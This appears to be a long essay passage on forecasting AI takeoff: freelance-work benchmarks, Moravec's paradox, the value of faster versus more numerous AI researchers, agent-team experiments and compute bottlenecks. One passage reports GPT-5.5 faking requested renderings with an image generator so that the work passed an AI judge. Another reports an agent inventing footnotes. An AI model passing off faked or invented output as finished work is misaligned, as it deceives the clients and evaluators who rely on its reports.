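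OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a test of expert-level mathematics. Astra is newer than Fable 5 and would probably do better on the freelance projects, but it would have to do far better to match its math score.

Project length alone doesn't explain the unevenness. The Center for AI Safety finds that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as projects get longer. Models still can't transcribe music or test a real-time computer game properly, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

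Work with pictures and design software seems especially hard for AI. In one project, a client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images of it. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured model and then faked the images with an image generator. An AI judge would have to open the 3D file in the right program to notice this, and agents are bad at that too. When the Center used an AI judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%.

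METR's time horizons offer one clue to how many years apart AI's best and worst skills are. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's main figures, and that both were doubling about twice a year. Closing a 40-fold gap takes 5.3 doublings and a 100-fold gap takes 6.6, so computer use was roughly three years behind. If both doubled three times a year, it would be about two years behind.

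The Remote Labor Index suggests a shorter delay. The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, rose about sevenfold in nine months. Two more increases of that size would take the success rate to 58% in April 2027 and 91% in January 2028, a little over a year after Astra's result in mathematics. These dates are extrapolated from only two data points, measured with different set-ups, so they could easily be wrong by a year or more.

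Either delay would leave AI well ahead of most people at its best skills, though neither is close to two decades. The rapid rise is also the kind of evidence Erdil said would change his mind. He told Barnett he would become more optimistic if he saw clear, rapid improvement on a trustworthy test of *agency*, the ability to carry out plans and adapt them when something unexpected happens. Freelance projects test more than agency, but an agent without it would finish few of them.

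### What a perfect score would leave out

Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index wouldn't show that AI could do all remote work. Brand and Burnham point out that each project comes with clear instructions and only the files it needs. An office worker has to find the right files among hundreds of irrelevant ones, often while handling other assignments, and has to know the company's policies and plans. One benchmark they review, APEX-Agents, adds irrelevant files to tasks in banking, consulting and law. In February 2026, the best score on it was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval, which doesn't add such files. The irrelevant files may not be the main reason for the difference, because the two benchmarks also use different tasks and grading methods.

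According to Scale Labs, the Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It excludes projects that require direct contact with clients, such as tutoring and customer service, and projects whose results take a long time to judge, such as improving a website's position in search results. But it favours work that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, and models tend to be weak at such work. Its scores therefore probably understate how well AI does at remote work that consists mostly of text.

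Brand and Burnham expect that high scores on such benchmarks would change jobs rather than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking. Epoch AI gives the example of its own podcast, which staff mostly prepare for by writing questions in advance. If AI could write better ones, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions, which nobody had thought of as the obstacle.

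So the last skill AI needs may be one that no benchmark measures. AI could then score nearly 100% on all these tests for years before it could do every remote job, and would presumably keep improving at the tested skills meanwhile.

### Moravec's paradox and the order of automation

The roboticist Hans Moravec offered an explanation of which skills come last. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was hard or impossible. He thought this was because the parts of the brain that handle sight and movement had evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, Erdil says Moravec also estimated how much computation the brain's visual system does, and found that it was far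 beyond what computers of the 1970s and 1980s could do.

Erdil builds on the evolutionary explanation. The human genome has only about three billion letters, far too few to specify the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. Evolution could therefore shape only the brain's overall design, its methods of learning and some basic instincts, not an adult's knowledge. Natural selection improves these traits slowly, so the brain should be best at tasks that are both very old and very important for survival and reproduction.

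Evolution may not have improved an ability much even if the ability is old. Communication is ancient, but Erdil argues that being good at it brought little benefit when other members of the species were bad at it. This could be why computers can exchange information so much faster than people. Abstract reasoning is valuable but too new for evolution to have improved it much. Erdil expects AI to catch up with people first at tasks like these, particularly when it can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime.

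He also suggests recognising them by how much people differ in ability. People should differ little in an ability that evolution has strongly optimised. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as someone else's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. A large gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, is therefore a sign that AI will master the task early.

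This theory fits badly with the idea that the first AI workers will be no smarter than people. If the theory is right, AI first learns the skills in which the best people are far ahead of the median, so it has the most time to catch up with the best people in those skills. The skills it learns last are ones in which people hardly differ, so matching the median person is almost the same as matching the best. Erdil thinks agency and common sense are among the missing skills, and that nearly everyone has them to some extent. Once AI has them too, it could be about as good as the best people at nearly everything, though it might still be slow and expensive at the tasks it learned last, as Erdil expects.

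In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox. A fair test would compare how hard a representative set of tasks is for people and for AI. But researchers tend to ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to confirm the paradox.

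This matters less for remote work than for tasks in general, because employers don't keep paying people for work they can't do, and ordinary software already does most of what is easy for computers. But it does make the paradox a poor guide to what comes next. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, but researchers had only recently begun to run them on graphics chips. This is roughly what one would expect from Moravec's estimates of computing power, but the evolutionary theory couldn't be used to predict when it would happen.

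Erdil's forecasts have a mixed record. In December 2024, he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, along with software engineering, novels, music and digital art. Mathematics and programming have gone as he expected, although models were already improving quickly at both when he wrote. Some musical and visual work is still beyond the best models. A year before that forecast, he had thought a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad would take about twice as long as it did.

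The weakest-skill argument requires only that AI learns some skills well before others, in any order, so it doesn't depend on Moravec's paradox. Narayanan's more serious objection is that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for AI to master early. Reasoning about an open-ended problem in law or science takes common sense, which AI still lacks. Chess and mathematics tests have clear rules and answers, so success at them might not carry over to such problems. If most valuable skills depend on the same common sense, AI could learn them all late and at about the same time, and wouldn't have years to get ahead at any of them.

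He also suggests that AI's reasoning may run into the same limits as ours. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately who won, but no one can quickly and accurately judge millions of legal arguments for an AI. Medical reasoning can't go far beyond what medicine has discovered. In such fields, AI might reach the level of a good professional and then improve slowly, so two extra years would make little difference. I expect this to hold back legal judgement much more than programming or mathematics, where answers are often easy to check. OpenAI says that Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

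### When a job needs every skill

Being superb at some skills may not help an AI much if the job also requires skills it lacks. Erdil argues in his conversation with Barnett that mathematics is only one input to technological progress, which probably has hundreds of other bottlenecks, so automating mathematics alone wouldn't produce a flood of inventions. A lack of other skills would explain why models that know more than any person are still much less useful than a person with the same knowledge would be.

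His argument is most convincing about the period before full automation. Barnett suggests that the most important effects may require all the skills together, in which case AI's value could jump when it gains the last one. Erdil agrees that one can't simply extrapolate from AI's effects so far. Once AI has the last skill, it can use its other abilities in whole jobs, and how much this helps depends on what was causing people's mistakes.

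Suppose a typical tax adviser makes ten mistakes in every hundred returns, eight in law or arithmetic and two from misunderstanding what the client did. An AI that never makes legal or arithmetical mistakes, but understands clients only as well as the typical adviser, would make two mistakes instead of ten. If eight of the adviser's ten mistakes came from misunderstandings instead, the same AI would still make eight. Clients would hardly notice the improvement in the second case, even though the AI would be just as good at tax law as in the first.

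AI can also use a strong skill to avoid relying on a weak one. The Epoch AI researcher who tried to automate parts of his own job asked agents to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. The best attempt copied the main text but made up the footnotes. An agent that was bad at clicking through menus might do better by writing a program to transfer the text. If such workarounds are common, AI could do every remote task acceptably while some of its skills were still below human level. Full automation would then come sooner, and the stronger skills would have less time to get ahead of people's.

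### Copying the best worker

AI could also be better than the median worker because a company can run as many copies of the same model as its chips allow. The best programmer in the world can work full-time for only one employer at a time. If a model could do her job as well as she does, thousands of companies could use it at once. They would have no reason to use a model of average ability instead, unless it was cheaper.

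How much we gain by replacing workers with copies of the best one depends on the job. If the best mathematician is ten times as productive as the median one, replacing a thousand median mathematicians with copies of the best would be like having ten thousand median mathematicians. The gain would be much smaller in routine bookkeeping, where a very good worker may not do much more than an ordinary one.

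Erdil replies that AI already has this advantage, yet it doesn't show up in revenue per chip. But no AI model is yet an excellent all-round worker. Fable 5 fails at more than four-fifths of the freelance projects, and a company that runs a thousand copies of it gets the same weaknesses in every copy. So we can't use today's revenue to judge how valuable copies would be if the model could do the whole job.

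A better reason for doubt is that developers may not know how to make a model as good as the best worker. Erdil thinks there is a more than 80% chance that a trillion tokens showing models making and carrying out plans could easily be enough to fix their lack of agency, but no such data exists yet. Barnett suggests recording people at work, then letting the model practise and learn from its successes. Most recordings would presumably show ordinary workers, so a model that only imitated them might end up closer to the median than to the best. Practice could take it further, but only if the developer could reliably tell excellent work from acceptable work.

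Part of the best workers' value also comes from being better than their rivals. If both sides in a lawsuit hire copies of the same outstanding lawyer, neither is more likely to win, and the same is true of advertising agencies competing for the same customers. Research is different, because a better chip design or a new drug is useful even if every rival has equally good researchers. So copying the best AI researcher could matter far more to takeoff than the average gain across remote jobs would suggest.

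## What speed is worth compared with more copies

A company that can copy an excellent AI researcher can use the same chips to run either many copies at human speed or far fewer copies many times faster. The choice hardly matters for sorting invoices, but in research, fifty researchers usually get less done in a year than one equally good researcher who works fifty times as fast.

### Why fifty workers fall short of one fast worker

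Suppose a project would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days are steps that must be done in order, such as studying one result before choosing the next experiment. Fifty people could split the other 90 days of work and finish the project in 11.8 days, but adding more people could never bring the total below 10. One person working fifty times as fast would finish in two days, provided her equipment kept up.

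Researchers also duplicate each other's work. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a company with twice the workers and machines can make twice as much, but a second copy of the same discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can find different useful things to do. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

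A team also has to keep its members informed. Fifty people form 1,225 pairs, any of which might need to talk, while a researcher working alone only has to remember her own earlier work.

AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so they duplicate more of each other's work. He suggests that one Einstein working with one Bohr might have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred Einsteins. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, and Greenblatt and Lifland assume that developers have largely solved this problem in their scenario.

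### Effective labour

A simple formula captures the difference between speed and numbers. If *n* copies each work at *s* times human speed, then

effective labour = s × n^λ

where one researcher at human speed counts as 1. The exponent λ, the parallelisation exponent, is normally between 0 and 1. Speed counts in full because a team that does everything twice as fast gets through the same year in six months, including its meetings and dead ends. Doubling the number of copies multiplies effective labour only by 2^λ, which is about 1.4 if λ is 0.5.

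| λ | Effective labour of 50 copies at human speed | Copies needed to match one that is 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.2 | about 460,000 |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | about 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | about 270 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

Nobody knows the right value for AI research. In the discussion of Greenblatt and Lifland's post, one participant used 0.4, which was about the harshest estimate he had heard of. He believed it came from studies of software engineering.

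Trammell thinks any constant λ overstates what large teams can do, because even a small one implies that a company could speed up research without limit by adding copies. He argues that only so many researchers can work usefully at any moment. That limit depends on what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing up research, running the parts at the same time and combining the results. Beyond the limit, extra copies would add nothing, but faster ones could still shorten the thinking between experiments.

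The effect on takeoff then depends mainly on how quickly the limit rises. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the AI workforce grows, the limit makes no difference. If it improves more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology in general, research still accelerates explosively, but later. If it improves just enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research could raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which of these is right.

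### When fewer, faster copies pay

Speed usually costs extra, so a company with a fixed budget has to give up some copies to get it. Suppose that the budget pays for *N* copies at normal speed. A faster copy does *s* times as much work per hour, and each unit of that work costs *c* times as much, so running it for an hour costs *s* × *c* times as much. The budget therefore pays for N/(sc) fast copies, and their effective labour is

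s × (N/(sc))^λ

compared with N^λ for the normal ones. The fast copies do better when *s* is greater than (sc)^λ, which rearranges to

c < s^((1−λ)/λ)

The size of the budget cancels out. What remains is the highest price premium that a given speed-up is worth:

| λ | Highest price per unit of work for 2.5 times the speed | For 10 times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.5 times normal | 215 times normal |
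| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, a budget that covers 1,000 normal copies would cover 25 copies that run ten times faster and cost four times as much per unit of work. If λ is 0.5, the 25 fast copies supply 50 units of effective labour and the 1,000 normal copies supply 32. If λ is 0.7, the fast copies supply 95 units and the normal copies supply 126.

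OpenAI's Fast mode costs twice the normal rate for 2.5 times the speed, so a company should buy it if λ is below about 0.57. Erdil found that the last doubling of speed on H100s would raise the price about 170-fold, which would be worth paying only if λ were below 0.12. So even a company that cares a lot about speed would choose a speed well below the maximum.

The *s* in the formula is task speed, which may rise much less than thinking speed. In the earlier payroll example, a model that wrote ten times as fast finished the job only about 1.4 times as fast. If λ is 0.5, that speedup would justify paying at most 1.4 times as much per finished job. Extra speed is most valuable in work that is mostly thinking, with little waiting for tests or people.

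### What teams of AI agents have achieved

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) comes close to directly testing serial against parallel work. It gave single agents and teams of agents the same total number of steps, so each team member took fewer steps than an agent working alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, which tests finding information, teams whose members worked independently scored 35% lower than a single agent, while better-coordinated teams did slightly better than a single agent. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, independent teams scored 2% higher than a single agent and teams with a central coordinator scored 19% lower.

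If λ is below 1, a team should always do worse than a lone agent in a comparison like this, because it has traded serial steps for extra members. The teams' small gains show that the formula leaves something out. Several agents can try different approaches, while a lone agent that goes wrong early may waste the rest of its budget.

Adding agents has helped with some research problems and not others. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents in parallel raised the average best score on a programming contest problem by 21% over a single agent. The extra agents brought no gain on nanochat-autoresearch, the task in the set most like ordinary AI research, though one task is weak evidence. Letting the agents communicate improved the result by 13% on one problem and made it slightly worse on another.

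Sharing results can even be harmful if everyone then pursues the same idea. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of AI agents on speeding up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. Agents that shared what they learned and had specialised roles produced faster kernels than independent agents in all seven comparisons, reducing running times by 1.9% to 27.5%. They beat agents that shared results without roles by as much as 33.9%. In at least one comparison, sharing without roles must therefore have produced kernels about 10% slower than independent agents did.

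Coordination itself can use few tokens. In *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), the coordinator used at most 0.51% of the tokens, compared with 8% to 11% in an older system. Duplicated work and steps that must be done in sequence are therefore more serious obstacles to large teams.

Customers may often do better by letting one agent think for longer instead of using a team. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared single agents with teams on building web applications, using two models at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much, but the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. Vals AI suggests more reasoning effort as an alternative, which means buying serial work instead of parallel work.

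The penalty also seems to grow with team size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that adding agents made each one more efficient at first, but then coordination overhead outweighed the benefits. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), Anthropic tested teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks and found that scores kept rising as teams grew, but by less and less.

*Avalon-M1* reports a much larger team, with around 10,000 agents working at the same time in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. But human researchers moved insights between groups, and nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so we can't tell how much the number of agents helped.

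None of these experiments gives a value for λ, because a benchmark score doesn't measure the labour needed to achieve it. A 21% higher score might take twice the labour or twenty times as much. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time.

### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

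Greenblatt and Lifland approach the value of speed from the opposite direction. Instead of estimating how much faster researchers would help, they ask how much slower ones would hurt. Their thought experiment compares three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has expanded quickly | Level of the world's 100 best |
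| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. About 300 of its researchers and engineers are experienced, and it hired most of the others over a few years. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its AI researchers work fifty times as fast as people, so they get fifty years of working time in one calendar year. The company still has ten million chips, but each chip would seem fifty times slower to these researchers, so the table lists only 200,000.

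SlowCorp, the reverse case, has as much total compute as NormalCorp but only a week to use it, a fifth of the staff and nobody above median ability. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of algorithmic progress in at most about a tenth of its year, or roughly five weeks. If going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp makes progress at least ten times faster, he argues, then going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed it up about as much. His best guess is a factor of around 20, which would let AutomatedCorp make a year of NormalCorp's progress in about 18 days.

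The labour formula gives a much bigger number than the guess of 20. Greenblatt and Lifland say their staffing figures are roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between SlowCorp and NormalCorp and 0.3 between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp. With those exponents, the first step multiplies effective labour by about 155 (50 × 5^0.7) and the second by about 160 (50 × 50^0.3), without counting the better researchers. Anyone who guesses 20 is therefore already assuming that progress rises far less than labour, as one would expect if the company had no more chips to run experiments on.

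The calculation also shows how much depends on speed. AutomatedCorp's 200,000 fast copies do as much total work as ten million copies at human speed. But with λ at 0.3, the ten million copies, 2,500 times NormalCorp's staff, would multiply effective labour by only about 10, compared with 160 for the fast copies. With λ at 0.5, the figures are 50 and about 350. So if Erdil is right that the first AI workers will be little faster than people, a company with as many chips and equally able AI researchers would get much less effective labour than AutomatedCorp does.

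### Is slowing down the mirror image of speeding up?

The argument assumes that making researchers faster and more numerous helps about as much as making them slower and fewer hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons why this might be wrong, including that each extra researcher adds less as a team grows. They allow for this by making SlowCorp's staff only five times smaller than NormalCorp's, while AutomatedCorp's is fifty times larger. A drop in the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 is a large penalty, and it fits the diminishing returns seen in experiments with agent teams.

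Start-up time may be another asymmetry. A person might spend most of a week working out what to do, so a year could be worth much more than 52 separate weeks. This would make SlowCorp look worse than it should. Greenblatt suggests giving SlowCorp's staff two weeks instead of one, with the same total compute. He adds that fifty years might also be worth more than fifty separate years, since researchers would switch between projects less often, but he concedes that a one-week limit probably hurts people more than a one-year limit.

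The comparison also treats the best researchers unevenly. SlowCorp loses everyone above the median, while AutomatedCorp raises everyone to the level of the world's best but has no one better than NormalCorp's best researchers. If a few outstanding people produce most of the important ideas, losing them could hurt more than adding thousands like them would help.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the similar possibility that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers couldn't replace one genius. This would hurt SlowCorp badly, but it is little evidence about the value of having 200,000 geniuses instead of a few hundred. A symmetrical version of the thought experiment would make AutomatedCorp's best researchers far better than any human. Greenblatt chose not to do this because the human range is easier to imagine and probably closer to what the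 first AI researchers will be like. If AI has surpassed the best people at mathematics and programming by then, as seems likely, the real situation will be somewhere between his version and the symmetrical one.

His general answer is to imagine aliens who think fifty times more slowly than we do, have no researchers better than our median, and own as many chips as we do. If they ran the same thought experiment about becoming as fast as us and concluded that extra speed would hardly help, they would be wrong, since we presumably make much faster progress than they would. We therefore need a specific reason to think that returns to speed run out just above human level.

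I find this argument persuasive against anyone who merely has a feeling that faster researchers wouldn't help much, but less so against someone who has a reason to think so. The balance between researchers and chips might be one such reason, because AI companies chose their current staff and methods to suit the chips they have. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, partly because the compute used in research has already grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012.

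### Objections from readers

One reader questioned whether SlowCorp is good evidence about the value of labour. Its staff would have 625,000 chips each but only a week to use them, which is too short for an ordinary large training run. They would also be using methods developed for a world with far fewer chips per researcher. If AI had always had so few researchers and so many chips, researchers would have found ways to finish training runs in a day and automated much of the routine work of comparing settings. A SlowCorp with those methods would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the reader had no idea by how much.

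This makes SlowCorp weaker evidence for the tenfold estimate, because part of the company's trouble comes from the sudden change rather than from slow researchers. AutomatedCorp would suffer less from a sudden change, since its staff would have decades of working time to adapt. The upgrade could still be worth a factor of ten or twenty.

Another reader proposed a revised SlowCorp. Every company would have 200,000 H100s for fifty years, and they would differ only in how much their staff worked. SlowCorp's 800 employees would each work one four-hour session a year, or 200 hours in all, close to the 168 hours in the original week. NormalCorp's employees would work 40 hours a week for one month a year, and AutomatedCorp's would work nonstop.

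The reader expected the revised SlowCorp to achieve much more than the original, though still much less than AutomatedCorp. A company generally can't finish a training run ten times sooner by using ten times as many chips, so 500 million chips for a week are worth less than 200,000 chips for fifty years. Greenblatt and Lifland had asked readers to ignore this difference because they only wanted to compare labour, and the reader agreed in principle but could not do so.

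The revised version is the better thought experiment because nobody has to ignore anything, but it doesn't make slow researchers look much more useful. The staff would have only fifty chances to look at the results of a large experiment and decide what to try next. If they made a simple mistake setting one up, they might not discover it until the following year. I expect they would make far less than a tenth of AutomatedCorp's progress, although that is also an intuition.

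A third objection was that a thousand AI research groups might duplicate each other's work, discovering the same 20 things fifty times over, and that dividing up the work could get harder faster than the number of groups grows. The reader who raised this thought a tenfold speed-up more likely than a twentyfold one. But most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. Even if its extra copies were useless (λ = 0), its effective labour would still be fifty times NormalCorp's. The estimate would fall much more if the AI researchers were only five times as fast as people.

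### Which work AI would take over first

If speed is so valuable in research, companies will probably use fast AI there before they use AI for everything else. Some of Erdil's critics therefore argue that AI will be far beyond human level by the time it automates the last remote jobs.

In work that divides easily, such as processing invoices, λ is close to 1 and it is worth paying almost nothing extra for speed. In research, with λ at 0.5, it is worth paying up to ten times as much per unit of work for a tenfold increase in speed. When chips are scarce, research teams can therefore outbid invoice processors for the fastest service, even if their work is equally valuable to begin with.

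Work usually varies in value. Suppose an early AI worker needs 20 H100s to work at human speed, and each rents for $2 an hour. At $40 an hour, it is too expensive to replace a bookkeeper who earns $30, but much cheaper than an AI researcher who costs $250. Even if running it ten times faster tripled the price per unit of work, an hour's worth of research would cost $120, less than half the researcher's hourly wage, and would take six minutes.

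In this example, AI can do bookkeeping just as well as research, but it takes over research first because of the price. AI can't take over all remote work until chips get cheaper or it needs fewer of them. Meanwhile, the fast AIs doing research would be looking for ways to make AI cheaper and more capable.

How far beyond human level AI would be when it can first do all remote work depends on what holds up the last jobs. Suppose that AI can already do research, and that the last remote job needs three more years of progress at the old rate. If using AI for research triples that rate, AI can do the last job after one year, and its other skills have also had three years' worth of progress. Without the speed-up, AI would have reached the same level after three years, so faster research would have brought full automation forward without making AI any smarter when it arrived.

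But if the last job depended on something AI researchers couldn't speed up, such as learning from business deals that take two years to succeed or fail, AI would have to wait two years to learn it while its other skills got six years' worth of progress. A large lead in ability is therefore most likely if the last jobs need slow real-world experience, the kind of obstacle Erdil stresses.

Erdil replies that automating a researcher's job shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. If AI learns research last, or nearly last, there is no long period in which fast AI researchers can improve everything else. But this reply works only if research is close to the hardest remote work. If he means that research is about as hard to automate as a typical remote job, AI will master it well before the hardest jobs, which his own standard for full automation includes.

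The evidence so far partly supports him. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic also reports that its internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of development for any sustained period. Models can translate half a million lines of code in days, so programming must be much easier for them than the rest of a researcher's job.

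If AI made 60% of a researcher's work twenty times faster and left the rest unchanged, projects would go only 2.3 times as fast. At 90%, they would go about seven times as fast. Large gains come only when AI can do nearly all of the job, including the messy parts that Erdil thinks people overlook.

But AI can't yet do most other remote work either, as its 16% success rate on freelance projects shows. And an AI researcher wouldn't need every skill that remote workers have, such as transcribing music or designing bathrooms, which are still hard for AI. I expect AI to master research before it can do every remote job, though perhaps only a year or two before, because judging which experiments are worth running may be one of the harder skills to learn.

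Erdil calls his own arguments against a software-only takeoff "not very strong", and thinks such a takeoff would be about as likely as not if they failed. The difficulty of the job is only one of these arguments. He also puts much more weight than his opponents do on shortages of data and of compute for experiments, which could hold back AI researchers no matter how early they arrived or how fast they worked.

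## How limited computing power restrains faster AI research

An AI researcher that thinks fifty times faster than a person still has to wait for experiments to finish, and experiments need chips. Erdil therefore thinks an acceleration driven only by extra thinking would probably stall. So how fast takeoff could be depends on how far extra thinking can make up for scarce experiments.

### Why thinking isn't enough

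Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work. They have to train a model with it and compare the result with a model trained the old way. Suppose a company sets aside 200,000 H100s for experiments, and a convincing test takes 2,000 of them for five days. The company can run 100 tests at a time, or 7,300 a year. Researchers who think fifty times faster still can't run more tests, and each one seems to them to take 250 days.

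Automated researchers could use their waiting time to check code for mistakes before a run, look for failing tests to stop early, and design single tests that answer two questions. They could also run a hundred times as many tests, each a hundredth of the size. But small tests can mislead. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements work on small models and then fail on large ones. Other ideas only work on large models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, so a small test would have led researchers to drop one of the most important ideas of recent years.

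AI companies already use most of their research compute for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models, and 90% to experiments. People who expect a fast takeoff also take into account how much compute experiments need. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading company uses 35% of its compute for large experiments and only 5% to 10% for running the AI researchers. The disagreement is about how much more AI researchers could learn from the same experiments.

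### A formula for labour and experiments

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, separates two research skills in its forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). Coding is the ability to turn ideas into working experiments, and *research taste* is the ability to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results.

The model combines coding labour with compute in a formula that economists call a production function with constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

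X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

X is the amount of experimental work the company completes. C is compute for experiments and L is labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. By default, the model raises the number of chips to the power 0.65, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as much compute. It raises the amount of parallel labour to the power λ, which is about 0.5. The weight α sets the relative importance of compute and labour.

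The number ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, a company short of chips can use more labour instead. At 0, more of either input always helps, but by less and less. Below 0, the scarcer input limits the result, and adding more of the plentiful one eventually makes almost no difference. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution instead, which is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). The AI Futures Project's median for ρ is about −0.155, so labour and compute replace each other slightly less easily than at 0.

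The table shows what happens if the labour input L becomes fifty times larger or smaller while compute stays the same. It weights labour and compute equally, which is a simplification.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 50 times the labour | Slowdown from a fiftieth of the labour | Speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 18.6 | 2.7 | no limit |
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | no limit |
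| −0.155 | 0.87 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 87 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 2 |

If ρ is −1, slowing researchers down hurts progress far more than speeding them up helps. A company with a fiftieth of the labour can't use most of its chips, while a company with fifty times the labour already uses its chips about as well as it can. SlowCorp could then be 25 times slower than an ordinary AI company, and we still couldn't infer much about how fast AutomatedCorp would be. If ρ is −0.155, the two effects are much closer in size, and the argument from slow companies to fast ones mostly holds.

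The weights matter as much as ρ does. If labour has a weight of a quarter instead of a half, and ρ is −0.155, fifty times as much labour makes research only 2.2 times as fast. Even unlimited labour couldn't make it more than 6.4 times as fast. Someone could therefore accept the AI Futures Project's value for ρ and still expect a strong bottleneck.

But the model also multiplies X by research taste, since a company with better taste learns more from the same experiments. With λ at 0.3, AutomatedCorp has about 160 times the effective labour of an ordinary company, which by the formula would make research about eight times as fast. For Greenblatt's guess of twentyfold to hold, AutomatedCorp's researchers would need taste about 2.6 times as good. This isn't absurd, since in the AI Futures Model a one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the taste of a median one.

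### Attempts to measure the elasticity

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used per employee between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should respond by using much more compute per employee, while one that needs a fixed ratio of the two should hardly respond at all.

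Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when the price of compute halves relative to wages, companies use about six times as much compute per employee. Companies could then easily substitute compute and labour for each other, and a shortage of chips wouldn't stop AI researchers from speeding up progress.

Whitfill and Wu's other estimate accounts for the growing size of models. When the largest models take ten times as much compute to train, a test close to that size does too, so they replaced compute with the number of tests a company could run at the size of its largest models. This gave a σ of −0.10. In their theory σ can't be negative, but the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

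Both results come from just 27 yearly observations and rough data. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much compute most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized tests the same for every company in every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. That estimate effectively reflects only how staff numbers moved with prices and training compute, so it is very weak evidence that experiments limit research.

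The difference between the two estimates greatly affects whether a runaway acceleration is possible. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress can then accelerate without end only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set off the same acceleration without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. But the ceiling can be high. In the table, it is 87 times today's output if ρ is −0.155, and a company that got even a tenth of the way there would transform AI within a few years.

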